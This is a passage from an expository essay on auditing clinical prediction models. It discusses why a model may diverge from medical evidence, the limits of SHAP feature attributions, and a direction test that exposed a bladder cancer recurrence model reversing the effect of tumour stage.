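An auditor could avoid that doubt by changing one input and seeing how the prediction changes. This test uses the model's own output, so there is no separate explanation that could be unfaithful. But the auditor has to choose what to change. An X-ray has many features, and few people would think of swapping a letter on it until a heatmap had highlighted the letter. The networks' poor results at new hospitals showed that something was wrong but didn't identify the cause.

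Cinà and colleagues argue that researchers don't have to choose between validating a model and explaining it. Clinical trials are slow and expensive, and explanations could help researchers discard implausible models before starting one. Explanations could also suggest which patient characteristics to balance between trial groups.

An imperfect explanation can still be useful in this way. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring accept in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) that post-hoc explanations can't reliably detect when a model relies on a misleading correlation. But they cite an experiment in which explanations helped people to predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. An auditor can easily check such a prediction on the model itself, so a wrong one wastes only a little time.

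They also note that human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and that medicine relies on those reasons anyway. This is a fair argument against banning imperfect explanations from hospitals, but it doesn't help much in a search for faults, because an expert's plausible but inaccurate reasons can also hide a mistake.

Auditors need explanations less for finding known risk factors than for finding unexpected cues, such as letters on an X-ray. An auditor already knows from a guideline to test diabetes, and the test works whether or not a SHAP chart gives diabetes a high score. An explanation is more useful once the model has failed the test and the auditor wants to know what it uses instead. Testing only the factors that an explanation highlights would be risky, because it is unlikely to highlight a factor that the model ignores.

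## The case that a gap with the literature need not be a fault

Suppose an auditor changes a patient's diabetes status and the predicted risk stays the same. According to the third position, this shows that the model differs from the literature, but the auditor still has to work out whether the difference is a mistake. *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning* (2026), which compares what models rely on with the symptoms clinicians consider critical, warns that strict criteria may label a model as misaligned even when it partly agrees with clinicians. A gap has six common causes, several of which leave a model safe in the hospital that built it but dangerous elsewhere.

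### A proxy carries the information

A model can ignore a diagnosis because another input carries the same information. The 55-year-old woman's PREVENT risk was 8.0% with diabetes and 3.5% without. Suppose a model uses prescriptions for semaglutide, originally a diabetes drug, and that in its training data everyone with diabetes took the drug and nobody else did. If she has diabetes, the model can then give her the correct 8.0% without using the diagnosis.

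This model is safe as long as doctors prescribe semaglutide to the same patients, but they now also prescribe it for weight loss. An otherwise identical woman without diabetes who takes it to lose weight would get a prediction of 8.0% instead of 3.5%, and a woman who controls her diabetes by diet would get 3.5% instead of 8.0%.

A change in record-keeping can do the same damage. In *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023) point out that two hospitals may use the same coding system for laboratory tests but give equivalent tests different codes. A model that relies on one hospital's code won't find it at the other. Even so, they don't think a model is cheating when it uses indirect clues. A radiologist also wants to know who ordered an X-ray and why, and Lasko et al. see no reason a model that can infer such things shouldn't use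 them.

### Prediction and causation

Many clinical studies estimate a factor's effect on patients. A prediction model only estimates what the factor adds to the prediction beyond the model's other inputs, and the two estimates can have opposite signs.

*The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model of COVID-19 deaths among more than 17 million British adults gave current smokers a lower risk than non-smokers. The model's developers warned against interpreting this causally, but policy-makers at first took it to mean that smoking was protective, and France almost left smokers out of its measures to shield vulnerable people.

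The model also included respiratory disease, which smoking can cause. If smoking made COVID-19 deadlier only by damaging the lungs, a model with a perfect measure of lung damage would need no smoking term. That would explain a smoking effect of zero, but not a negative one. A non-smoker with lung disease probably has it for another reason, such as an inherited weakness. If that weakness also makes COVID-19 deadlier, smokers will look safer than non-smokers among people with lung disease.

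Van Geloven and colleagues also discuss PREDICT, a model built on the records of over 400,000 people in New Zealand. It gives one woman who smokes a five-year cardiovascular risk of 11% if she takes blood pressure drugs and 8% if she doesn't. The difference probably comes from a history of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out, rather than from the drugs. That history would both raise her risk and lead doctors to prescribe the drugs.

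Models like these can be safe for estimating the risk of patients who resemble those in the data, but they are unsafe for predicting what would happen if a patient stopped taking a drug or started smoking. They can also go out of date. If doctors began to treat milder high blood pressure, taking the drugs would be a weaker sign of danger, and 11% would be too high.

### Too little variation or poor records

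A model trained in a clinic where every patient has diabetes cannot learn how diabetes affects risk. This gap is harmless within that clinic but serious if the model is used elsewhere. The same problem occurs with treatments. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models for patients on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 included only patients who had received ECMO, so none of the data showed how patients would do without it. Yet the stated main aim of 11 of the studies was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

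The case is different when records are poor, because the factor still affects the patients. The first published version of QRISK, a British cardiovascular risk score, found no relationship between cardiovascular risk and the ratio of total cholesterol to HDL ("good") cholesterol. *Multiple imputation for missing data in epidemiological and clinical research* (Sterne, White and colleagues, 2009) explains why. HDL values were missing for 70% of patients, and the developers had used software to estimate the missing values from each patient's other data.

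The original method of filling gaps in the patient records had two errors. It left out whether patients had gone on to develop cardiovascular disease, so the estimates were too low for people who later had heart attacks. It also calculated the cholesterol ratio from separately estimated values, which produced some extreme results. The link with cholesterol was clear among patients with complete records, and a better method of filling the gaps gave a similar result.

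This gap was a fault, and the model wasn't safe even where it was built. If a doctor had entered a new, accurate cholesterol reading, it would have had almost no effect on the prediction. Better record-keeping wouldn't have helped until somebody refitted the model.

### The treatment paradox

The treatment paradox occurs when a harmful factor looks protective because patients who have it get more intensive treatment. *The treatment paradox*, a page from a research project on birth outcomes, gives the example of fever during labour. Fever can lead to metabolic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the baby's blood, but it also prompts doctors to do a caesarean. In a model that leaves out caesareans, fever can therefore appear to protect the baby.

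Some simple arithmetic shows how strong the treatment has to be. If it prevents a fraction *e* of deaths and a share *t* of patients receive it, then

$$\text{observed risk} = \text{untreated risk} \times (1 - t\,e)$$

Suppose that, with ordinary care, pneumonia would kill 20% of patients with asthma and 10% of other patients. Suppose also that 90% of the patients with asthma go to intensive care and none of the others do. If intensive care prevents 60% of deaths, the observed risk with asthma is 20% × (1 − 0.9 × 0.6), or 9.2%, so asthma looks slightly protective. If intensive care prevents only 50% of deaths, the observed risk is 11%, and asthma looks almost harmless. Weaker treatment effects like this leave the factor underweighted but don't reverse it. A complete reversal takes a very effective treatment that nearly everyone with the factor receives, so an auditor who finds one should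 consider other causes too.

Lasko and colleagues argue that the real pneumonia model estimated how likely patients were to survive with the usual hospital care, while its users wanted to know who would survive at home. The original researchers had openly assumed that survival would be similar in both settings for low-risk patients. Lasko and colleagues therefore criticise the later repair, in which an expert corrects the asthma term by hand, because the other patients' predictions still assume hospital care.

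The unrepaired model is safe for its original question, such as estimating how many inpatients will die, until treatment changes. It is unsafe for deciding who gets treatment, because those decisions change the care its predictions depend on. Van Geloven and colleagues see a similar problem in QRISK3, a later version of QRISK that British doctors use to decide whether to prescribe statins. Its developers ignored statins that patients started during the ten-year follow-up, so a patient may have a low predicted risk partly because similar people later took statins.

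Adding treatment as an input should restore the expected direction for fever, but the treatment's own effect can then be misleading, as in the PREDICT example. Van Geloven and colleagues recommend models that estimate a patient's risk under each option, such as with and without a statin. Building such a model requires data from randomised trials, or causal methods that depend on assumptions about why patients were treated.

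### Other patients, periods and outcomes

The published evidence may also describe a different group of people. *The value of aspartate aminotransferase and alanine aminotransferase in cardiovascular disease* found no significant association between total cholesterol and cardiovascular disease in British primary care records. A significant association does appear in the original Framingham model, which was based on a long-running American cohort study. The cholesterol data were complete, unlike in the QRISK error, which looked similar. The paper's explanation is that the Framingham researchers measured fasting cholesterol in untreated people, whereas the British records didn't show whether patients had fasted.

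Differences in how the outcome is defined matter too. Lasko and colleagues report that a sepsis model from Epic, an electronic health records company, performed worse in a later evaluation partly because the evaluators defined sepsis more carefully.

A model that differs from the literature may fit its own patients better than the published figures do, and forcing it to match those figures could make it worse. It needs retesting before another hospital uses it, or if its patients change.

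Restricting a model to established causes does not necessarily make it more accurate in new settings. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) describes this restriction as one way to make clinical models work in new settings. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested it on 16 prediction tasks, some of them in health, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* On every task, models that used all available inputs were more accurate than models limited to causes, both in the original setting and in new ones. The models limited to causes also lost at least as much accuracy when applied in a new setting.

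*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that the relationship between several of the causal inputs and the outcome changed from one setting to another, while some non-causal inputs were stable. The paper defends causal reasoning in principle but concedes that, in practice, the effect of a known cause can change when a model is used in a new setting. Still, Nastl and Hardt measured accuracy across whole populations, so their result doesn't show that a model can safely reverse the direction of a factor's effect when that factor affects only a small group.

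### The evidence is wrong

For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return. A model in which the extent of surgery made no difference would have looked faulty to most of them. Clinical trials later showed that their belief was false.

A hospital should be slow to use this defence, because it turns a finding about the model into a claim about the disease. Most surprising findings fail when they are checked again, as Liu and Yang found in their stroke audits. A prediction that depends on a supposed discovery may be accurate where the model was built, but nobody knows whether it will stay accurate until researchers test the discovery in other patients or, if it concerns a treatment, in a trial.

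### Is validation enough?

Working out which of these reasons applies can be hard work, and some philosophers think it matters more whether the model works. Grote traces this view, reliabilism, to Alex John London in 2019 and to Durán and Jongsma in 2021. Reliabilists argue that medicine should hold AI models to the same standard of evidence as its other interventions. Theories about disease are often wrong, as the history of breast surgery shows, so rejecting an accurate model because its explanations look odd could harm patients. On this view, the pneumonia model made no error about asthma because it correctly predicted deaths under standard care, and the mistake was planning to use it for a decision that nobody had tested.

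This argument depends on what the test measures. As the pneumonia data showed, a test has the same bias as the training data if its patients received the same care. Data from an outside hospital would also have that bias if the hospital treated its patients the same way.

Testing the model after doctors start using it can be misleading too, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. They imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours because they die sooner. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited most.

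Suppose 100 patients have slow tumours and 100 have fast tumours. With radiotherapy, 60 of those with slow tumours and 50 of those with fast tumours survive for six months, and the model's AUC is 0.55. Without radiotherapy, only 30 of the patients with fast tumours survive, so 20 more people die. The AUC nevertheless rises to 0.65, because the model now separates survivors from non-survivors better.

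Good calibration doesn't show that a model helps patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors use it to choose treatments, using it has not changed the outcomes it predicts. Their proofs cover a simplified case with one yes-or-no factor, where doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. The proofs show that good accuracy doesn't guarantee any benefit to patients, but they don't show how often accurate models do harm.

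A randomised trial would catch the radiotherapy mistake, because it would compare how long patients live with and without the model. Supporters of validation want such trials too, so the reply defeats only the weaker view that good predictions are enough. But Cinà and colleagues note that trials often include unrepresentative patients and can quickly become outdated. A trial in a hospital that sends every patient with asthma to intensive care wouldn't show that the model is safe in a hospital with no spare intensive care beds.

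### The risk of rewarding plausibility

If reviewers treat every gap with the literature as a fault, developers have a reason to prefer explanations that don't show any. Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) describes an extreme case, a separate text generator that learns from explanations written by people. The generator's explanations may be convincing, but nothing guarantees that they describe how the model reached its answer.

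Convincing explanations seem to affect doctors. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) reanalysed a study in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours from MRI scans, saw an AI model's answer with a heatmap, and then made a final decision. They also rated how well each heatmap matched their own judgement, from 0 to 10. The average rating was 6.5 when their final decision agreed with the model and 3.8 when it didn't. The study couldn't separate the cases where the AI had persuaded them from those where they would have agreed with it anyway.

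The same paper compared 16 explanation methods on a brain tumour task. Methods whose heatmaps overlapped more with the tumour also more often produced misleading explanations, meaning plausible heatmaps for wrong predictions. This is partly true by definition, since a method that always highlights the tumour will also highlight it when the model is wrong.

*Beyond Local Inspection* (2026) ranks explanation methods for heart tracings by how well they highlight the regions that guidelines use for diagnosis. It makes no claim about faithfulness, meaning how closely each method follows the model, and deliberately leaves it untested because altering a tracing can produce a signal unlike any real heartbeat. It also uses only cases that the model diagnosed correctly, which can still hide a fault. *Causality in Explainable AI*, from CHAI, a British research hub on causality in health care, shows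 a brain scan that a model correctly classified as cancerous while relying on the patient's eyeball. A method that highlighted the tumour in that scan would have scored better on plausibility than one that highlighted the eyeball, but it would have concealed the problem.

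## Whether a low attribution score means the factor is ignored

A hospital that wants a faithful explanation will often start with SHAP. The results are usually summarized in a bar chart that ranks the inputs by the average size of their SHAP values across patients, regardless of sign. A factor at the bottom of this chart may be one the model ignores, but it can also rank low because few patients have it or because it has opposite effects that cancel out. With one common version of SHAP, an input that the model never uses can also score as highly as one that it does.

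### Two kinds of SHAP value

The Shapley formula uses *v*(*S*), the model's output with some inputs missing, so the software has to fill in those inputs. Interventional SHAP uses values from other patients, whether or not they fit with this patient's known inputs. Conditional SHAP uses only values typical of patients who match this one on the known inputs.

Suppose a cancer model has two inputs, tumour stage *s* and a laboratory measurement *p* that tends to rise with stage. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The model ignores stage and outputs *p*. One patient has *s* = 2 and *p* = 1.6, so the model outputs 1.6 for her, compared with an average output of 0.

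| Inputs the model has | Output, interventional | Output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Stage only | 0 | 1.6 |
| Measurement only | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Both | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The two columns differ only in the row where the model has just her stage. There, the interventional method fills in *p* from all patients, whose average *p* is 0. The conditional method fills it in from patients at stage 2, whose average *p* is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.

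With interventional values, adding stage never changes the output, so stage scores 0 and the measurement scores 1.6. With conditional values, stage adds 1.6 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, an average of 0.8. The measurement also scores 0.8, so stage gets half the credit even though the model doesn't use it.

The same calculation for any patient gives stage a conditional score of 0.4*s*. Plotted against stage, these scores form a rising line, as they would if the model had learned that advanced tumours are more dangerous. The patients at risk from this model have an advanced tumour and a normal measurement. A patient with *s* = 2 and *p* = 0 gets an average prediction, but her conditional scores are +0.8 for stage and −0.8 for the measurement.

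Conditional values can even hide a reversed effect. If the model were *p* − 0.3*s*, a higher stage would lower the predicted risk. For the first patient, the interventional score for stage would be −0.6, which reveals the reversal, but the conditional score would be about +0.4.

Interventional values measure how the model's output changes when it receives this patient's stage in place of someone else's, while conditional values measure how much knowing her stage would tell a person about the model's prediction. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither is right in general. When they used SHAP to pick which facts about a loan applicant to change, interventional values lowered the predicted risk of default much faster than conditional values did. When they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, conditional values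 found more of the 40. Whether a model ignores tumour stage is a question about the model, so interventional values are the right choice.

Conditional values are still useful for finding proxies. Chen and colleagues used the age, income, blood pressure and waist size of 25,535 Americans to train a model to predict death within five years. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional score was zero, but its correlation with the inputs gave it a nonzero conditional score. An auditor could use this to check whether a model's inputs stand in for a known factor that its developers left out, as long as somebody recorded that factor. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that looking at correlations can serve the same purpose. Conditional values are also harder to calculate, because the software has to estimate what is typical for every combination of known inputs (*A Comparative Study of Methods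 for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, 2023).

### Rare factors

For a model that adds up effects, the interventional SHAP value of an input is its coefficient times the difference between the patient's value and the average. Take a yes-or-no factor that adds *b* to the log-odds and is present in a share *q* of patients. Its SHAP value is *b*(1 − *q*) for patients who have it and −*bq* for those who don't. The bar chart shows the average size:

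$$q \cdot b(1-q) + (1-q)\cdot bq = 2bq(1-q)$$

This depends on how common the factor is as well as on how strongly it affects the prediction.

| Factor | Effect *b* | Odds ratio | Share of patients | Mean absolute SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong but rare | 2 | 7.4 | 1% | 0.04 |
| Weak but common | 0.2 | 1.2 | 50% | 0.10 |

The chart ranks the weak factor higher, and the rare factor would need an odds ratio of more than 150 to match it. This ranking is accurate for the whole population, because a factor that few patients have explains little of the variation in predictions. But a patient who has the rare factor gets a SHAP value of 1.98 for it, and this is the patient a doctor would worry about if the model ignored the factor.

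A better summary is the average SHAP value among patients with the factor minus the average among patients without it. In an additive model this is

$$b(1-q) - (-bq) = b$$

which is the model's coefficient, whatever the prevalence.

The difference also keeps its sign, which the bar chart doesn't show. Two factors with *b* = −2 and *b* = +2, each present in 1% of patients, would have the same bar of 0.04. To find a reversal like the one of tumour stage in the bladder cancer model, an auditor therefore needs the signed attributions plotted against the input's value.

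No summary of the scores can reveal underweighting by itself. For a 55-year-old woman, PREVENT adds 0.867 to the log-odds if she has diabetes. If 10% of women that age have diabetes, the mean absolute SHAP value for diabetes is 0.16. A faulty version that halved the effect of diabetes would give 0.08, but so would the correct version in a population where about 5% have it. The difference in SHAP value between women with and without diabetes doesn't depend on prevalence, and it is 0.43 for the faulty version. But readers can tell that 0.43 is too small only if they already expect about 0.87, for example from published odds ratios.

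### The reference group

In these formulas, *q* is the risk factor's prevalence in the reference group, the patients whose values fill the blanks. If an auditor at a diabetes clinic uses the clinic's own patients as that group, *q* is 1, and every patient's score for diabetes is *b*(1 − 1) = 0, however much the model depends on diabetes.

*Challenges and Opportunities of Shapley values in a Clinical Context* (Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) proves that a score of zero doesn't by itself show that a model ignores an input. Its example is a model that recommends treatment only to men who are eligible for surgery. In an all-male group, sex scores zero even though the model uses it. An interventional score other than zero for even one patient does show that the model uses the input somewhere, but only if the score is exact, and the software usually approximates. *The Inadequacy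 of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compared the SHAP tool's output with exact values and found that even the rankings of the inputs almost never matched.

The reference group also affects scores that aren't zero. Ter-Minassian and colleagues give the example of a heart disease model that adds a cholesterol measure to blood sugar, with equal weight on each. The average is 0.5 for cholesterol and 1.5 for blood sugar, so a hypothetical patient with zero on both gets scores of −0.5 and −1.5. A doctor might conclude that the model gives blood sugar three times as much weight, when the patient is just further from the average on that input.

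For a yes-or-no factor, a reference group of patients who don't have it is a good choice. Then *q* is 0, and in an additive model the factor's attribution for a patient who has it is the full *b*.

### Zero scores for factors that matter

In models where the effects of factors don't simply add up, a factor can score zero even with a sensible reference group, because it raises the output in some combinations with other factors and lowers it in others.

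Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang, computer scientists who work on logical methods of explanation, have spent several years collecting such cases. They call an input relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set of inputs that guarantees the prediction, and irrelevant if it belongs to none. A set guarantees the prediction if, with its inputs fixed at the patient's actual values, the prediction stays the same whatever values the other inputs take. The set is minimal if removing any input from it would break the guarantee.

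*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example of a model with two yes-or-no inputs, which we can call diabetes and smoking. The model outputs 1 for anyone with diabetes. Without diabetes, it outputs 1.5 for smokers and −0.5 for non-smokers. All four combinations are equally common, so the average output is 0.75.

For a smoker with diabetes, the model outputs 1. Removing the diabetes would change this output, but stopping smoking would not. Diabetes alone guarantees the prediction, so it is relevant and smoking is not.

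The Shapley value of diabetes is the average of its effects when it is added first and when it is added second. When neither input is known, the average output is 0.75, and adding the patient's diabetes raises it to 1, a change of +0.25. When the patient is already known to smoke, the average is 1.25, and adding diabetes lowers it to 1, a change of −0.25. The two changes average to zero. By the same method, smoking, the irrelevant input, scores 0.25, which is the entire difference between the patient's output and the average.

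Calculating the scores for all four kinds of patient shows how much this could hide.

| Patient | Output | SHAP value of diabetes | Output with diabetes status switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoker with diabetes | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Smoker without diabetes | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Non-smoker with diabetes | 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Non-smoker without diabetes | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

If the output is a risk score, this model reverses the effect of diabetes in smokers, because having it lowers their score from 1.5 to 1. Yet every smoker's SHAP value for diabetes is zero. The signed summary doesn't reveal the reversal either. The average SHAP value for diabetes is +0.25 in patients who have it and −0.25 in those who don't, and this difference of +0.5 makes diabetes look like an ordinary harmful factor. Switching each patient's diabetes status, as in the last column, exposes the reversal.

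This model is made up, so it doesn't show how often real models behave this way. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) checked all 65,534 functions that turn four yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output, excluding the two that always give the same answer. In 11.9% of them, a relevant input scored zero for at least one combination of inputs. This happened in about 4% of all the cases checked. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proved that such functions exist for any number of inputs. But most of the 65,534 functions look nothing like a model trained on patients, so the percentages don't indicate how often a clinical model would give a relevant input a score of zero.

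Some of the cases are also less alarming than they sound. The proof uses a model whose output copies the first input if the third is 0 and the second input if the third is 1. When all three inputs are 1, the third is relevant but scores zero, but flipping it alone wouldn't change the output because the first two inputs are equal. A zero might therefore satisfy someone who wants to know what would happen if this one factor changed.

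The reverse problem, where irrelevant inputs get non-zero scores, occurred in over 99% of the four-input functions, but it matters less to an auditor. Smoking is irrelevant to the prediction for the patient with diabetes, but it affects predictions for patients without diabetes, so a non-zero score still correctly shows that the model uses smoking.

Ter-Minassian and colleagues argue that the problem with Shapley values is how people interpret them. Marques-Silva's group now also defends Shapley values themselves, and *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the problem only to the choice of *v*(*S*). The fix is to set *v*(*S*) to 1 if fixing the inputs in *S* guarantees the prediction and to 0 otherwise. For the smoker with diabetes, diabetes then scores 1 and smoking 0, as they should. Létoffé and colleagues report that their tool for estimating these corrected scores runs about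 as fast as SHAP, and that its rankings often differ greatly from SHAP's.

However, the corrected scores can't show whether a factor raises or lowers risk. They are never negative, because fixing more inputs can't break a guarantee. When the output is a probability, someone also has to decide how large a change counts. If the threshold is five percentage points, a factor that moves the risk by four points may count as irrelevant, so an underweighted factor could look ignored.

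### Zero scores for every patient

In the diabetes example, the zeros disappear among non-smokers. But even a score of zero for every patient doesn't prove that the model ignores the factor. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives a counterexample, a model with two inputs where all the real data points lie on a ring. The output depends on the first input, yet that input's interventional score is zero at every point on the ring.

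This is possible because interventional values mix one patient's inputs with another's, which can create unrealistic combinations, such as an advanced tumour with perfectly normal blood tests. A model's output for these combinations is arbitrary because it wasn't trained on any, but that output still affects the scores of real patients.

They solve this by shuffling each column of the data separately before calculating the scores, so that the scores also cover the unrealistic patients. They prove that if an input's exact score is then zero everywhere, the input can safely be removed from the model. The guarantee is weak for scores that are merely small. If a model with *d* inputs outputs a probability, and one input's average absolute score on the shuffled data is at most *ε*, then some version of the model without that input differs from the original by a mean squared error of less than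 *d*²*ε*. The pneumonia model had 46 inputs, so an average score of 0.001 gives a bound of 46² × 0.001, or about 2.1, which is useless because probabilities can't differ by more than 1. To guarantee a mean squared error below 0.01, the score would have to be under five millionths. The guarantee is also an average over the population, so, like the bar chart, it can miss the effect of a rare factor.

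### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) contains the proof about SHAP that Oh cited. The proof covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if a patient's scores add up to the difference between the model's prediction for that patient and its average prediction. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of one curve per input, each input's score depends only on its own curve. SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

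The theorem concerns using an input's score for one patient to infer how the prediction would respond to a modest change in that input. It assumes that the input varies continuously and that the reference group includes values outside the range of changes in question. It also assumes that the family of possible models includes ones that behave in any given way near the patient and are made of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition, but linear regression does not.

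Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the patient and any score, some model has both. A score of zero is therefore compatible with a flat response, a steep rise or a steep fall. It follows that any rule for deciding from the score whether the model responds to the input must satisfy

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Here sensitivity is the rule's worst-case chance of recognising a model that responds to the factor, and specificity is its worst-case chance of recognising one that doesn't. Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for each, and no rule based on the score can guarantee a better trade-off.

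If a model has a single input, the score is the patient's prediction minus the average prediction. When predicted risk rises steeply in a straight line with blood pressure, a patient with exactly average blood pressure still scores zero. If the risk is flat around a patient's blood pressure but lower for most other people, the patient gets a positive score even though small changes in blood pressure wouldn't affect the prediction. The score compares the patient with the whole reference group, so it can't be relied on to show how small changes in an input would affect that patient's prediction.

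Medical researchers do make this inference, although it isn't valid in general. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials in which the researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the survival results.

The theorem is narrower than its title suggests. It does not cover a yes-or-no factor such as a diabetes diagnosis, because such a factor cannot change by a small amount, although the smoking example shows that a score of zero can mislead there too. It concerns one score for one patient, whereas an auditor can plot the scores of thousands. It is also a worst-case result, so it does not show how often trained models behave this badly.

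Bilodeau and colleagues address that last point with a proof and an experiment. They prove that, under certain conditions, the score has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of the simple one-input curves *ax*ⁿ − *x* with *a* drawn at random. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets (five tables and three sets of images), none of them clinical, and tested whether scores could predict the effect of moving one input by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the example sometimes did much better on tables, but not on images. These results are a good reason not to use SHAP to predict the effect of a slightly higher blood pressure, but they are weaker evidence about larger contrasts, such as having diabetes or not.

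*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the theorem is unsurprising, because one number per input shouldn't be expected to capture a very complicated model. It presents as more pessimistic its own result that attribution fails for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and it proposes scoring groups of inputs together. In the cancer example, stage and the laboratory measurement would share one score. This avoids an arbitrary split, but it would also hide the fact that the model ignores stage. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down which models could have produced it. They prove that, by this standard, SHAP is not informative about decision trees in general. They also work out conditions under which explanations become informative, which mostly amount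 to knowing beforehand that the model is simple.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times with different inputs, which works for any model whose output can't change too abruptly. For ten continuous inputs, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would find more than 90% of the cases where a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. For a yes-or-no factor, two runs per patient are enough.

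### Which score to use

An auditor using SHAP to look for ignored factors should choose interventional values, because conditional values can give a nonzero score to an input the model never uses. If the model adds effects on the log-odds scale, the scores should be in log-odds too. For example, the score for diabetes in PREVENT depends on whether the patient smokes when it is calculated on the probability scale, but not when it is calculated in log-odds.

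The reference group should be patients who lack the factor but otherwise resemble the patient in question. The summary should keep the sign of the scores and compare patients who have the factor with those who don't, separately in groups where the effect might differ, such as smokers and non-smokers. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a checklist for researchers to report how they filled in missing inputs and which reference they used. Readers need both facts to interpret a low score in a published chart.

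The narrowest reference group is the patient herself with only the factor changed. Her SHAP value for diabetes is then her prediction with diabetes minus her prediction without it, and every other input scores zero. For the smoker in the table, this gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which shows the reversal that was not visible in the usual SHAP value. This calculation is the same as changing one input and observing the change in the prediction, so the auditor might as well run that test from the start.

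If changing the factor doesn't change the prediction, the model may still get the information from a proxy. The auditor can check this by comparing the model's average predictions for real patients with and without the factor. In the cancer example, changing the stage has no effect, yet patients at stage 2 get an average output of 1.6, well above the overall average of 0. The model therefore detects most advanced tumours through the laboratory measurement. It misses advanced tumours in patients whose measurement is normal, so the auditor should examine those records next.

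## A bladder cancer model that reversed tumour stage

*Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* describes a model trained on real patients' data to predict whether bladder cancer would return after surgery. Saram Abbas and colleagues changed one input at a time and found that the model had mostly reversed the effects of tumour stage and two other known factors. They then retrained it so that it could not reverse them.

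### The trial and the model

The data came from BOXIT, a British trial in which Kelly, Tan and colleagues (2019) tested whether celecoxib, an anti-inflammatory drug, makes bladder cancer less likely to come back, and found no clear benefit. The trial enrolled 472 patients at 51 hospitals between 2007 and 2012, all with cancer that had not reached the muscle of the bladder wall. A Ta tumour is confined to the bladder's lining, while a T1 tumour has grown into the tissue beneath it. Carcinoma in situ is a flat, aggressive cancer of the lining that can occur alone or beside another tumour. Doctors consider T1 tumours and carcinoma in situ more advanced than Ta.

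Abbas and colleagues left out 37 patients who had no recurrence but had less than two years of follow-up. Of the remaining 435, 153 (35.2%) had a recurrence. The model used XGBoost, a program that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree can use several inputs, unlike the trees behind the pneumonia model's curves, so no single curve shows the effect of stage.

The model had 18 inputs. The researchers specified that a higher value for any of these seven should never lower the predicted risk: tumour stage, tumour grade (how abnormal the cells look), number of tumours, tumour diameter, rate of earlier recurrences, carcinoma in situ and age. They took these directions from two published risk systems, one from the European Organisation for Research and Treatment of Cancer (EORTC) and one from the European Association of Urology.

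They divided the patients into five parts, trained the model on four and tested its accuracy on the fifth, repeating this until each part had been the test set once. They did this with ten different divisions, which gave them 50 versions of the model.

### The direction test

The test works as follows:

1. Take one patient and one of the seven factors, and note the predicted risk.
2. Change the factor to the next-worse value that occurs in the data, for example from Ta to T1, and leave the other 17 inputs alone.
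3. Run the model again and count a violation if the predicted risk has fallen.
4. Repeat this for every patient who has a worse value to move to, for every factor and in all 50 versions.

The violation rate for factor *j* is

$$V_j=\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i=1}^{n_j}\mathbf{1}\!\left[f\!\left(x_i^{\,j+}\right)<f(x_i)\right]$$

Here *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the model's prediction for patient *i*, *x*ᵢʲ⁺ is the same patient with factor *j* one step worse, and *n*ⱼ is the number of patients tested. The bracket equals 1 if the predicted risk falls and 0 otherwise.

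| Known factor | Tests in which predicted risk fell | Largest fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Carcinoma in situ | 90.2% | 20.2 |
| Tumour stage | 74.3% | 21.8 |
| Tumour grade | 74.3% | 17.5 |
| Age | 40.0% | 20.4 |
| Tumour diameter | 26.6% | 6.6 |
| Number of tumours | 19.7% | 11.9 |
| Rate of earlier recurrences | 7.6% | 10.8 |

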